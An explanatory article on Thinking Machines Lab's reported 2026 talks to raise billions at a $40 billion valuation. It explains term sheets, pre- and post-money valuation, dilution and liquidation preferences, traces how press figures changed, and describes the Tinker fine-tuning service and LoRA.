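# Thinking Machines Lab's funding talks at a $40 billion valuation

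## The company and how a startup funding round works

Thinking Machines Lab is an American artificial intelligence company founded in February 2025 by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI. In September 2026 The Information reported, in *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*, that the company was negotiating with investors for $1 billion or more, at a price that valued it at no less than $40 billion before their money came in. The company wanted the money to train models, rent computing infrastructure and hire staff, according to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, which cites the same report.

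Murati announced in September 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* lists five co-founders of her new company: Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. The company had about 30 employees when it made its name public, with Murati as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer and Schulman as chief scientist, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). Reuters' *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* noted that nearly two-thirds of that first team had worked at OpenAI.

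Thinking Machines Lab says in its statement of purpose that it wants to solve three problems: scientists' understanding of advanced AI systems has not kept up with the systems' abilities, a few top laboratories hold most of the knowledge of how to train them, and ordinary users find them hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The company also said it would build systems that work alongside people, instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, also started by former OpenAI staff, which it saw as more single-minded in pursuing AI more powerful than humans.

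The company's business grew out of the problem of adapting AI models. It sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models (train an existing model further on chosen data or tasks) on hardware that Thinking Machines runs for them. It also has three models of its own. It released Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters. It introduced Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, at first only through Tinker (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

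### From a proposed price to money in the bank

A company that needs more cash than its customers bring in can borrow or sell part of itself. In a priced round, it creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price per share. The money goes to the company. Founders, employees and earlier investors keep their shares and receive no money unless they separately arrange to sell some of them.

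Very young companies often put off setting a price, and may issue a convertible note instead. According to the glossary of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2024), this is a loan that can turn into another security, typically preferred stock at the next funding round, and companies use it because they are difficult to value so early. In a priced round, the company and its investors must agree on a valuation.

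The process usually starts with a lead investor, who negotiates the price and terms that the other investors then accept. The lead investor is often a venture capital firm, which gets most of the money it invests from its limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. Limited partners don't choose the individual investments, but the firm keeps them informed, and news of a private deal can get out that way. Some of the details about Thinking Machines came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing backer, which had briefed its limited partners, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026).

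If the company likes the lead investor's proposal, the two sides sign a term sheet, a summary of the main terms: the amount invested, the valuation, the type of shares and the investors' rights. Many American deals start from a template published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. The lawyer Hron (2023) recalls that every venture firm had its own preferred terms before the NVCA issued its first set of model documents in 2003.

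Signing a term sheet does not complete the sale. NVCA's template, *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020), states that it "is not a commitment to invest," and it binds the company only to keep the terms confidential and not to shop for a better offer. Carta's *Term sheets*, a guide from a company that provides software and services to startups, describes the valuation and the investors' rights at this stage as a letter of intent. Walking away can still have legal consequences. A footnote in the NVCA template cites *SIGA v. PharmAthene*, a 2013 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a promise to negotiate in good faith in line with a term sheet, even though the term sheet was unsigned and marked "Non Binding Terms" on every page.

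Other investors join around this time. The lead commits a sum and says how much it expects from everyone else. Holloway's *Essential Terms*, a guide for founders, gives the example of a lead who puts in $1.5 million and expects another $1.5 million in total from the rest. If the others offer less than that, the round shrinks or the lead invests more. If demand is strong, the company may sell more shares than planned or ask for a higher price.

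Then the lawyers and accountants get to work. In due diligence, the investors examine the company's finances, contracts and legal position, and they can still pull out or reopen the terms if they find something they dislike. A sample term sheet in LegalZoom's *Series A Term Sheet* makes the deal conditional on several further things, among them:

- approval by each new investor's investment committee, where it has one
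- waivers from any existing shareholders with a right to buy new shares before outsiders can
- no unexpected event that seriously harms the business.

Foreign investment can lead to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government body that checks such deals for national security risks. According to the NVCA template, a full review may take months.

The round closes when the parties sign the final contracts, mainly the stock purchase agreement, and the investors exchange their money for new shares. The NVCA template allows more than one closing and includes a footnote on adapting the wording if investors will pay in stages or only once the company reaches agreed milestones. An announced amount can therefore be larger than the cash a company has received so far.

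Talks are the first stage of this sequence. In September 2026 The Information reported that Accel, a venture capital firm that already owned shares in Thinking Machines, was "in talks to lead" the round, so the round did not yet have a confirmed lead investor or a term sheet that others could join. "None of it is signed," The Next Web wrote three days after the first report. At that stage the price is one side's proposal or a figure the two sides are still negotiating, the amount depends on investors who have not committed, and any of them, including Accel, can drop out without breaking a contract. A signed term sheet would narrow the range of outcomes but not make the terms final. According to the NVCA template, the parties often negotiate terms further between term sheet and closing. Thinking Machines had already held one set of talks, at a higher price, that ended without a deal in late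 2025.

### Valuation, dilution and annualized revenue

The valuation in a term sheet is a way of arriving at a price per share. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company just before the new investment comes in. Lawyers divide it by the number of existing shares to get the price of each new one. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment, and it gives the fraction of the company that the new investors will own:

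**new investors' share = investment ÷ (pre-money valuation + investment)**

Suppose a company has 8 million shares, and investors agree to put in $2 million at a pre-money valuation of $8 million. Each share costs $1, so the company issues 2 million new ones. There are now 10 million shares, the post-money valuation is $10 million, and the new investors own $2 million ÷ $10 million, or 20%.

The same arithmetic gives dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares. A founder with 4 million shares owned half of this company before the round and owns 40% afterwards, because there are now 10 million shares in total. Her stake has not necessarily lost value, because the company now has an extra $2 million in cash, but she has a smaller share of the votes and of any future profits.

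It matters a good deal which valuation people mean, and they often don't say. Holloway warns founders that venture investors commonly offer a "valuation" without specifying pre-money or post-money. Here is what an offer of "$2 million at a valuation of $8 million" amounts to under each reading:

| | $8 million is pre-money | $8 million is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the investment | $8 million | $6 million |
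| Value after the investment | $10 million | $8 million |
| Price per share | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| New shares issued | 2 million | about 2.67 million |
| New investors' share | 20% | 25% |

News reports also differ in whether they give a company's valuation before or after the investment. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) uses the figure before the investment, while Reuters reported the $12 billion valuation after it. Both describe the same funding round, in which the company raised about $2 billion.

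Investors normally insist on calculating the share price from a fully diluted count, which Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines as the number of shares that would exist if every option, warrant, convertible note and similar claim turned into common stock. The count includes the option pool, the shares that a company sets aside for employees, even those it has not yet granted. At a given valuation, a larger pool raises the count and so lowers the price of each share.

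Mondaq's *Term Sheets Decoded* gives an example in which investors put $2 million into a company at a pre-money valuation of $10 million and require that valuation to include a 10% option pool. The company must create $1.2 million worth of new options before the deal closes. At the new share price, existing stakes are then worth $8.8 million rather than the headline $10 million. The new investors get one-sixth of the company with or without the pool, so the earlier owners bear all the dilution from it.

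Investors often judge whether a price is high or low by comparing it with revenue. A fast-growing startup may have had very little revenue over the past year, so it tends to quote annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that took in $2 million last month has annualized revenue of $24 million, even if it opened only three months ago and has earned $4 million in total. The measure is reasonable when customers pay steadily but can mislead when they buy in bursts, because one large job in the chosen month is counted twelve times. The "few hundred million dollars" that PYMNTS gives for Thinking Machines is annualized revenue.

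### Why a private valuation is not a market value

In the example above, investors paid a total of $2 million for 2 million shares at $1 each, and the company then had a post-money valuation of $10 million. That valuation multiplies the price of the newest shares by all 10 million shares, including the 8 million that did not change hands.

A startup's shares usually aren't all alike, so that shortcut can mislead. Founders and employees mostly hold common stock or options to buy it, while venture investors mostly receive preferred stock, which carries extra rights. The most important of these for valuation is the liquidation preference, a right to get money back before the common stockholders if someone buys the company or it shuts down. In a common version, investors can take either what they paid or their percentage of the proceeds, whichever is more.

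If the company in the example sold for only $5 million, the new investors' 20% would bring them $1 million, so they would take back their $2 million instead. The holders of the other 8 million shares would divide the remaining $3 million and get 37.5 cents a share, compared with $1 for each new share. The NVCA template also offers a "participating" version, in which the investors would first take their $2 million and then 20% of the remaining $3 million, for $2.6 million in all. Holders of the older shares would then get 30 cents a share.

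A new share pays at least as much as an old one in any sale, and more in a bad one, so it is worth more. Applying its price to every share therefore overstates what the whole company would sell for. The size of the overstatement depends on the company's prospects. With the simpler kind of preference, new and old shares pay the same once the sale price reaches $10 million, because 20% of the price is then at least the $2 million that the investors put in. In the NVCA template, preferred shares also convert automatically to common stock, and lose their preference, when the company goes public in a large enough offering. Investors who are confident of such an outcome will not pay much extra for the preference.

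New investors may get other protections too. The NVCA template includes a veto over selling the company, over creating shares that rank equal to or above theirs, and over borrowing beyond a set limit. It also contains an anti-dilution clause for the case where the company later sells shares more cheaply. Suppose the example company, now with 10 million shares, has a bad year and sells 5 million more at 50 cents. The template's formula lowers the price at which the earlier investors' preferred shares convert into common stock:

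**new conversion price = $1 × (10 million + 2.5 million) ÷ (10 million + 5 million) = about 83 cents**

The 2.5 million is the number of shares the new money would have bought at the old price of $1. Each preferred share now converts into 1.2 common shares instead of one, so the 2 million preferred shares convert into 2.4 million common shares, and the common stockholders bear the extra dilution.

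Investors and founders can also trade price against rights to some extent. An investor with the first claim on twice the money invested can accept a higher valuation than one without that right. Two companies with the same headline valuation may have sold shares with quite different rights, so outsiders can't compare them without seeing the terms.

A listed company's market value is also its share price multiplied by its number of shares, but that price comes from continuous trading among many buyers and sellers who can read the company's published, audited accounts. Anyone who thinks the shares are overpriced can sell. In a private round, the company negotiates the price with a few investors using confidential figures. Investors who think it is too high stay out, so the price reflects the views of the most willing buyers. No daily trading corrects it afterwards, and it may stand for a year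 or more until the next round.

American startups commission a separate estimate of the value of their common stock, called a 409A valuation after a section of the US tax code. Calhoun's *VC Terms for Early-Stage or Pre-Seed Founders* describes it as a third party's valuation that companies generally use to help set the price at which employees can exercise their stock options. A company can therefore have two valuations at once, one negotiated with investors for new preferred shares and one from an outside appraiser for the common shares its employees may come to own.

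## What was reported and how the figures changed

The Information published its story on Thursday, 3 September 2026. It described the raise as "billions" in the headline but only as "at least $1 billion" in the summary below. The valuation was at least $40 billion pre-money. Accel was in talks to lead the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia had discussed taking part, according to PYMNTS.

TechCrunch followed that afternoon with *Accel reportedly in talks to lead $1B round for Thinking Machines at $40B valuation*. Later on 3 September, The Information updated its own story and reported a round of $5 billion to $6 billion at the same valuation, with Nvidia supplying about half the money.

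The Information reported a round of at least $1 billion, which is consistent with $5 billion, so The Next Web is a little harsh in calling the earlier figure "the wrong one." The figure became misleading when other outlets dropped the "at least." Headlines at TechCrunch and PYMNTS give a flat $1 billion, although PYMNTS kept the qualifier in its text.

At a pre-money valuation of exactly $40 billion, investors would get 2.4% of the company for $1 billion, or 11% to 13% for $5–6 billion. The smaller sum would also have covered only a fraction of the cost of the computing capacity that Thinking Machines has agreed to deploy. The news site RuntimeWire pointed out this problem on the first day, before its staff had seen the larger figure.

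### Why the first figure lasted

TechCrunch and RuntimeWire published before the update, but two later reports did not reflect it either. According to The Next Web, Tech Funding News based an entire analysis on the smaller figure on 4 September. The same day, *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines* (Sunil, 2026), published on the news site The American Bazaar, still gave the amount as $1 billion, without "at least."

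The Information's paywall is probably one reason outlets kept reporting the old figure. The free summary still gave the figure as "at least $1 billion" after the article itself had changed, so a journalist without a subscription who went back to check would have found the old number. Some outlets also relied on other outlets' reports. Sunil, for example, cites TechCrunch as well as The Information. The Next Web's conclusion that "nobody was careless" is fair to the reporters who wrote on the first afternoon, but less convincing for those who wrote a day later.

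A reader who saw the $1 billion figure in five places was therefore seeing a single report repeated. TechCrunch did have its own source, but the new information from that person was about the company's revenue. For the round itself, TechCrunch relied on The Information, as the "reportedly" in its headline shows.

### Where the figures came from

The Information attributed its first version to "a person with knowledge of the fundraise." That could describe an employee, an investor, a banker or a lawyer, and each of them would see a different part of the deal. (PYMNTS refers to "unnamed sources," in the plural.)

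According to The Next Web, Amir Efrati, one of the reporters, wrote on X that the later details came from Andreessen Horowitz's briefing of its limited partners. It is unclear whether he heard them from someone at the firm or from a limited partner. If it was a limited partner, the figures had passed from the company to the firm to its investors before reaching a journalist, and qualifications such as "up to" or "if Nvidia agrees" are easily lost in retelling. The first report's source may also have belonged to this chain, in which case the update added detail but did not independently confirm the first version.

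Andreessen Horowitz had probably seen the proposed price and amount. It led the company's 2025 funding round, in which Accel also took part, according to Bloomberg, and a company about to issue billions of dollars' worth of new shares normally has to tell its large shareholders. Andreessen Horowitz would know much less about what Accel's partners or Nvidia's executives would finally approve.

The firm also had reasons to want the news to sound good. Limited partners wait years for a venture fund to pay out, and until then they judge it largely by the estimated value of its holdings. Andreessen Horowitz bought into Thinking Machines at a post-money valuation of $12 billion. At $40 billion before new money, the firm's shares would be worth up to 3.3 times as much on paper, depending on how many shares the company has issued since.

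The timing may matter too. On 31 August, three days before the first report, *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026) announced an expansion of the firm's fund for larger companies. ("a16z" is the firm's nickname.) The firm's website was promoting another new fund, the Machine Age Fund, at about the same time. A firm that is expanding its funds has good reason to tell its investors about a holding that may have tripled in value. But nothing links this briefing to either fund, and venture firms brief their investors regularly.

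The firm is unlikely to have invented the figures, because giving its limited partners false ones would risk lawsuits and make it harder to raise money from them again. It could more plausibly have been too optimistic, truthfully describing a deal under discussion but saying little about how it might fall through.

Earlier leaks about Thinking Machines have a mixed record. Bloomberg's June 2025 story on the previous round also relied on unnamed people, who described a deal that investors had already agreed to. The company's spokesperson declined to comment, and the figures turned out to be right. In late 2025, outlets reported talks at a valuation of $50–60 billion, but those talks did not lead to a deal. Like the late 2025 reports, the September 2026 stories concern negotiations.

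### Whether Nvidia's money is part of the total

The Next Web, which had seen the updated article, treats Nvidia's contribution as half of the $5–6 billion, or roughly $2.5–3 billion. *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation* (Park, 2026) reports that Nvidia is "separately" discussing an investment of about $2.5 billion, and that it is unclear whether this is included in the total or added to it. Which one is true affects how much of the company is for sale. The table uses $2.5 billion for Nvidia's investment and exactly $40 billion for the pre-money valuation.

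| | Nvidia's money is included | Nvidia's money is additional |
|---|---|---|
| Total new money | $5–6 billion | $7.5–8.5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $45–46 billion | $47.5–48.5 billion |
| All new investors' share of the company | 11–13% | 16–18% |
| Nvidia's part of the new money | 42–50% | 29–33% |

The reported total is much more likely to include Nvidia's money than to exclude it. According to The Information's update, Nvidia would supply about half of the round, which is possible only if the total includes its investment. If the investment were additional, Nvidia's share would be about a third.

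Park's article is also the weaker source. Its publisher, Forkast, labels Park a "Forkast mind" and advertises "12 minds reporting," which suggests that software wrote the text. The article also reports that the company's Tinker service launched in July 2026 alongside a new model, but customers had been able to use it since 2025. The word "separately" may just be a loose paraphrase of a report that listed Nvidia's contribution in a separate sentence.

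Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced on 10 March that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" in it, but did not give the amount. The company described that investment as already made, so it should not count towards the money under discussion in September.

### The November reports

On 5 November 2026, Business Insider reported that Thinking Machines was raising $5 billion at $40 billion pre-money, with Accel leading. Both numbers are at the bottom of the ranges reported in September, which were $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Two months of negotiation may have settled the terms without anyone bidding up the price, or a different reporter may have had a different source or rounded differently. On the November figures, the post-money valuation would be $45 billion and the new investors would own 11.1% of the company.

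Follow-up stories disagreed about how far the deal had progressed. Стаценко (2026) writes in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, on the Russian business site RB.RU, that the company is "preparing" to raise $5 billion at a valuation that "may reach" $40 billion. The article's browser-tab title presents the valuation as settled.

*Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a Chinese item from DoNews, reports that the company itself announced on 5 November that it was starting the round. The item neither quotes nor links to an announcement, and according to a disclaimer at the end, an AI model generated the text. Thinking Machines did make an announcement that day, but it was about Inkling 2 Small. DoNews covers that model and the funding in a single paragraph, so the AI may well have merged the company's announcement with a press report. The November terms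 are therefore best treated as Business Insider's reporting, not as terms the company has confirmed.

### Where the round stands

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the round had closed or collapsed, and no final amount or full list of investors. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, still lists a valuation of $12 billion and total funding of $2 billion. It covers the launch of Inkling 2 Small, so Sacra updated it on or after 5 November. But it is weak evidence that the round had not closed, because the $2 billion total leaves out Nvidia's investment in March, and the profile gives the company's founding year as 2024 in one place and 2025 in another.

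The new round could have closed privately, or the parties could still be negotiating. The company's silence doesn't show which, because it also declined to comment in June 2025 on a round for which it already had investors, and it has never disclosed the size of Nvidia's March investment. The last reported terms are those of 5 November.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Amount | Valuation | Investors named | Source of the figures |
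|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | The Information, first version | At least $1 billion | At least $40 billion pre-money | Accel, in talks to lead; Nvidia, discussing a part | One person with knowledge of the fundraise |
| 3 September | TechCrunch | $1 billion | $40 billion | Accel | The Information |
| 3 September | The Information, updated | $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion pre-money | Accel, in talks to lead; Nvidia, about half | Andreessen Horowitz's briefing of its limited partners |
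| 4 September | The American Bazaar (Sunil) | $1 billion | At least $40 billion | Accel | The Information |
| 5 September | Forkast (Park) | $5–6 billion, perhaps plus $2.5 billion from Nvidia | At least $40 billion pre-money | Accel, Nvidia | Unnamed earlier reports |
| 6 September | The Next Web | $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion pre-money | Accel; Nvidia, about half | The Information and Efrati's post on X |
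| 5 November | Business Insider | $5 billion | $40 billion pre-money | Accel, as lead | Its own reporting |
| 6 November | DoNews | $5 billion | $40 billion pre-money | None | A company announcement that it does not quote or link to |

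## How $40 billion compares with the company's earlier prices

Thinking Machines has completed one funding round at a published price, in 2025, when investors paid about $2 billion for new shares at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. A few months later the company sought a valuation of at least $50 billion and did not get it. The $40 billion valuation in the 2026 reports is several times the $10 billion valuation and about a fifth below $50 billion.

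### The seed round of July 2025

A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares, and most raise a few million dollars. In April 2025, when Thinking Machines was two months old, Reuters' *A16z eyes leading mega round in former OpenAI CTO’s startup Thinking Machines* (2025) cited four sources who said Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead a round that could value the company at $10 billion. Bloomberg reported the same pre-money valuation two months later, so the price discussed in April seems to have held.

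The company announced the round on 15 July. Andreessen Horowitz led it, and Reuters also lists as investors the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, Accel, the business software company ServiceNow, the network equipment maker Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street. Bloomberg adds Conviction Partners, and Sunil adds the venture firms GV and Lightspeed.

Thinking Machines had no product and no revenue at the time. Murati said that the first product would arrive "in the next couple of months," and Tinker followed in October. The $10 billion was therefore essentially a price for the team and its plans, negotiated in a very strong fundraising market. American startups raised $162.8 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly 76% more than a year earlier, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters cites. AI startups raised about 64% of that, roughly $104 billion.

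### The talks at $50–60 billion

On 13 November 2025, four months after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the company was in early talks about another round. Some of its sources put the valuation at about $50 billion and others said it could reach $55 billion or $60 billion, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025). The Information reported that the company was seeking up to $5 billion, and a second source put the valuation at $50 billion or more. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* relays that the company planned to spend the money on research, new staff and computing.

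It is unclear from these accounts whether the $50 billion was pre-money or post-money. With $5 billion of new money, a $50 billion pre-money valuation becomes $55 billion post-money. Bloomberg's sources could therefore have disagreed partly because they described one proposal in two ways, though that would not explain the $60 billion figure.

The company was still pursuing the round in mid-January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, although people often date the talks' failure to late 2025. On 16 January, Kahn and Goldman (2026) still gave the valuation as $12 billion in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Nvidia invested in March, without a published price. In May, Puck asked what the company had to show for its seed money in *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026). The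 talks probably ended that winter or spring, but the reporting gives no date.

It is also unclear whether anyone formally ended the talks. DoNews's AI-generated item says they broke down. The Next Web says only that they "did not close," which could also mean they faded out because no investor was willing to lead.

The Next Web cites departures from the company as part of the reason. Several leading researchers left in January, which The Information reported had "rattled" some existing investors. But the newsletter Sources reported that month, in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, that the company had already been struggling to raise money for a couple of months. People close to the company told the newsletter that it lacked a clear product or business strategy.

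Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* gives a fuller account. It looks like a partial reprint of a newspaper report on the website of an Indian company-registration business. It says three of the researchers who left were already unhappy that Thinking Machines lagged behind its rivals in releasing products and could not raise money at $50 billion. According to the article, they had urged Murati to strike a deal, and Meta had discussed buying the company, but the talks did not lead to a sale. If this is right, trouble raising money helped cause the departures, which then made raising money even harder.

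None of these accounts comes from an investor who turned the company down. Some may come from people who were leaving, who had a reason to describe its prospects as poor. The complaint about products is at least easy to check. In January 2026 the company had released only Tinker, and its own models were still months from release.

### Three ways to measure the rise

The Next Web describes the $40 billion valuation as "more than three times the seed," and Стаценко also says that the company's value has more than tripled. PYMNTS, following The Information, calls it a fourfold increase. Both figures are correct, but the first is measured from the seed round's post-money valuation and the second from its lower pre-money valuation.

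| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-money with old post-money | $40 billion ÷ $12 billion | 3.33 times |
| New pre-money with old pre-money | $40 billion ÷ $10 billion | 4 times |
| New post-money with old post-money, if the company raises $5 billion | $45 billion ÷ $12 billion | 3.75 times |

Only the first of these shows how much a seed investor would have gained. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had 1 billion shares before the seed round. At $10 billion pre-money, each new share cost $10, so the investors' $2 billion bought 200 million of them and brought the total to 1.2 billion. If the company issued no more shares before the next round, the new price would be $40 billion ÷ 1.2 billion, or $33.33 a share, which is 3.33 times what the seed investors paid.

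The real number of shares doesn't matter, because it cancels out:

**gain per share = ($40 billion ÷ number of shares) ÷ ($12 billion ÷ number of shares) = 3.33**

This works because both valuations cover the same shares. The $12 billion is their value just after the seed investors bought in, and the $40 billion is their value just before the next investors buy in. The founders' shares have risen by the same factor, from $10 to $33.33.

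The fourfold figure compares the value of 1.2 billion shares with that of 1 billion, so it includes the $2 billion that the seed investors paid in as growth. Comparing the two post-money valuations similarly includes the new investors' $5 billion. That ratio would be 3.4 if the company raised $1 billion and 3.8 if it raised $6 billion, although the share price would be $33.33 in either case. The post-money comparison is a reasonable measure of how much larger the company has become on paper, including cash, but not of anybody's profit.

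Coverage of the earlier talks had the same problem. Bloomberg compared the proposed prices with $12 billion and said they would "more than quadruple" the valuation, which fits $50 billion (4.2 times). PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion* applied "quadruple" to the top of the range, which is five times $12 billion. The Decoder described $50 billion as "more than five times" the previous round, which is correct only if the earlier figure is $10 billion and the new price was a little above $50 billion. Someone who read "more than five times" in January and "more than three times" in September could easily think the price had fallen by 40%, although the fall from $50 billion to $40 billion is 20%.

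### How much of the company the money buys

The table uses a pre-money valuation of exactly $40 billion and treats the seed investors as one group. They began with 16.7% of the company ($2 billion ÷ $12 billion).

| New money | Post-money valuation | New investors' share | Seed investors' share | Founders, employees and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $41 billion | 2.4% | 16.3% | 81.3% |
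| $5 billion | $45 billion | 11.1% | 14.8% | 74.1% |
| $6 billion | $46 billion | 13.0% | 14.5% | 72.5% |

With the invented share count, $5 billion buys 150 million new shares at $33.33 each. The seed investors still have their 200 million shares, which are now 14.8% of the 1.35 billion total. Those shares cost them $2 billion and are worth about $6.7 billion at the new price, a paper gain of $4.7 billion. The value of their holding is the same in every row of the table.

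If Nvidia supplies half of a $5 billion round, its $2.5 billion will buy 5.6% of the company, on top of the shares it already has. Accel would also add to its seed stake. The 14.8% covers only the seed investors' original shares, so the same firms may own a good deal more.

These sums leave out any shares that the company must have issued since July 2025, most obviously to Nvidia, which invested in March 2026. Thinking Machines Lab disclosed neither the amount nor the share price, and both affect the result. If Nvidia invested $1 billion at the seed price of $10 a share, it would have received 100 million shares. The $40 billion would then cover 1.3 billion shares at $30.77 each, and the seed investors' gain would drop from 3.33 to 3.08 times. If Nvidia paid $33.33 a share, the same $1 billion would have bought 30 million shares, and the gain would be 3.25 times.

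Issuing shares to employees also reduces the seed investors' return. The company employed around 150 people by May 2026, according to Puck, up from about 30 at its launch, and startups normally pay new staff partly in stock options. Some of these options may have come from a pool already included in the seed price. But if the new investors insisted on fresh options equal to 10% of the pre-money share count, that count would rise from 1.2 billion to 1.33 billion and the share price would fall to $30. The seed investors' shares would then be worth exactly three times what they paid, and after a $5 billion round they would own 13.3% of the company, worth $6 billion.

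Startups usually take back stock that departing employees have not yet earned, and Thinking Machines has lost several people who probably had large grants. Cancelling those shares would raise the price of the rest. But new funding and hiring have probably added more shares than departures have removed, so 3.33 times is more likely to be too high than too low.

### A rise or a cut

Efrati of The Information described the price as lower than the company had wanted but still high for such a young lab, according to The Next Web. Both claims are true, but the evidence for one is stronger than for the other.

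Investors put $2 billion at risk at the seed price, whereas the $50 billion was only a request. A company risks little by asking for a high price, and a seller who expects to negotiate will usually start above the figure it would accept. A leaked request can also help the company, because it suggests to other investors that demand is strong. The sources also could not agree on the requested figure to within $10 billion.

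The failed talks show that investors were unwilling to pay $50 billion that winter, at least on the terms they were offered. They don't show what investors would have paid, which could have been $45 billion or $15 billion, and no report mentions a counter-offer. The price those investors turned down was at least $50 billion, and no report says they were offered shares at $40 billion. The Next Web overlooks this when it writes that Accel must want the company "at a price its peers walked away from ten months ago."

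The size of the cut is uncertain too. The Next Web puts it at 20% or more, which assumes the $50 billion was pre-money. If it was post-money and included $5 billion of new cash, the company was asking for $45 billion pre-money, and $40 billion is 11% less.

The company asked for a $50 billion valuation, but nobody bought at that price. A sale at $40 billion would therefore not trigger an anti-dilution clause like the one in the NVCA template, unless Nvidia paid a higher price in March.

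At the lower price, the existing owners would still give up a larger share of the company for the same money. In November 2025 the company wanted up to $5 billion, the same amount that Business Insider reported a year later. That sum would have bought 9.1% of the company at a $50 billion pre-money valuation and would buy 11.1% at $40 billion. The difference of two percentage points is worth about $900 million at the new price.

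The rise in valuation is also an imperfect measure of progress. The 2025 investors were valuing a team, and much of that team has since left, so the two prices are for rather different companies. The July 2025 price may also not be the most recent one. Nvidia has invested since then, and if its March investment valued the company at close to $40 billion, most of the increase had already happened by that point.

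Valuations of other AI labs have risen too. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that a lab founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power raised $1 billion at four times its January valuation, which implies that it was worth about $1.5 billion in January. If the $6 billion includes the new money, the January investors' shares are now worth 3.33 times as much ($5 billion ÷ $1.5 billion), before accounting for any other new shares. Thinking Machines' seed investors would have the same gain, but over sixteen months instead of about nine. A single lab that made the news because its price jumped is a poor guide to the average, but its rise suggests that some of the increase at Thinking Machines came from investors paying more for young AI labs in general.

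Even so, the 2025 seed round is the better starting point for judging the new price. The $50 billion request is more useful as evidence about bargaining power, since the company lowered its asking price and by September 2026 had an investor in talks to lead the round. The $40 billion is also a figure from negotiations. It has somewhat more support than the $50 billion had, because reports two months apart gave the same price and the same prospective lead investor, but it will be comparable with the seed price only once investors have invested at that valuation.

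## What the company sells and the models it has built

Thinking Machines introduced four models of its own between July and November 2026 and gives away the weights of at least three. It charges for the computing needed to adapt and run models, mainly through Tinker, its fine-tuning service.

### How Tinker works

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. A large model does not fit on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, so an engineer has to split it across many GPUs, keep the chips synchronized and restart the job when one fails. Tinker handles this work. Customers write code as if for a single device and keep control of the training algorithm, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

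The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to Tinker's machines. Sacra lists four basic functions that it can call:

1. `forward_backward` runs a batch of the customer's examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates how a small change in each trainable number would affect the error.
2. `optim_step` uses those calculations to change the numbers slightly.
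3. `sample` makes the model generate text.
4. `save_state` stores the current version of the model. Customers can download these saved versions and use them elsewhere.

A simple job repeats the first two steps until the results stop improving. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, starts with `sample`. The model attempts a task several times, the customer's program scores the attempts, and the training steps make the better ones more likely. For example, a law firm could score draft contracts against its own checklist. Simpler fine-tuning services take a file of examples and return a finished model, so customers have less freedom to use such methods.

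Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes how the company asked its first model to train itself never to use the letter "e," which instructions alone can't reliably achieve. The model planned the job, generated training examples and a test, ran the training through Tinker and then loaded its new weights. This is a toy example, but businesses have the same reason to pay for fine-tuning, since some behaviour is hard to get from a model just by asking for it.

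### How LoRA makes training cheaper

Tinker doesn't adjust all of a model's parameters. It uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which needs less hardware and so costs less, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch. LoRA leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on:

**new weights = original weights + add-on**

Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 3 × 3 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning would have to find nine changes, one for each weight. LoRA instead finds a column of three numbers and a row of three numbers, and multiplies them together to get the nine changes. If the column is 1, 0, 2 and the row is 0.1, 0, −0.1, the changes are:

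| | Row: 0.1 | Row: 0 | Row: −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Column: 1** | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Column: 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Column: 2** | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Training six numbers instead of nine saves little, but the saving grows with the size of the grid. A 4,000 × 4,000 grid has 16 million weights. An add-on with 16 columns and 16 rows of 4,000 numbers each has 16 × 8,000 = 128,000 weights, or 0.8% as many.

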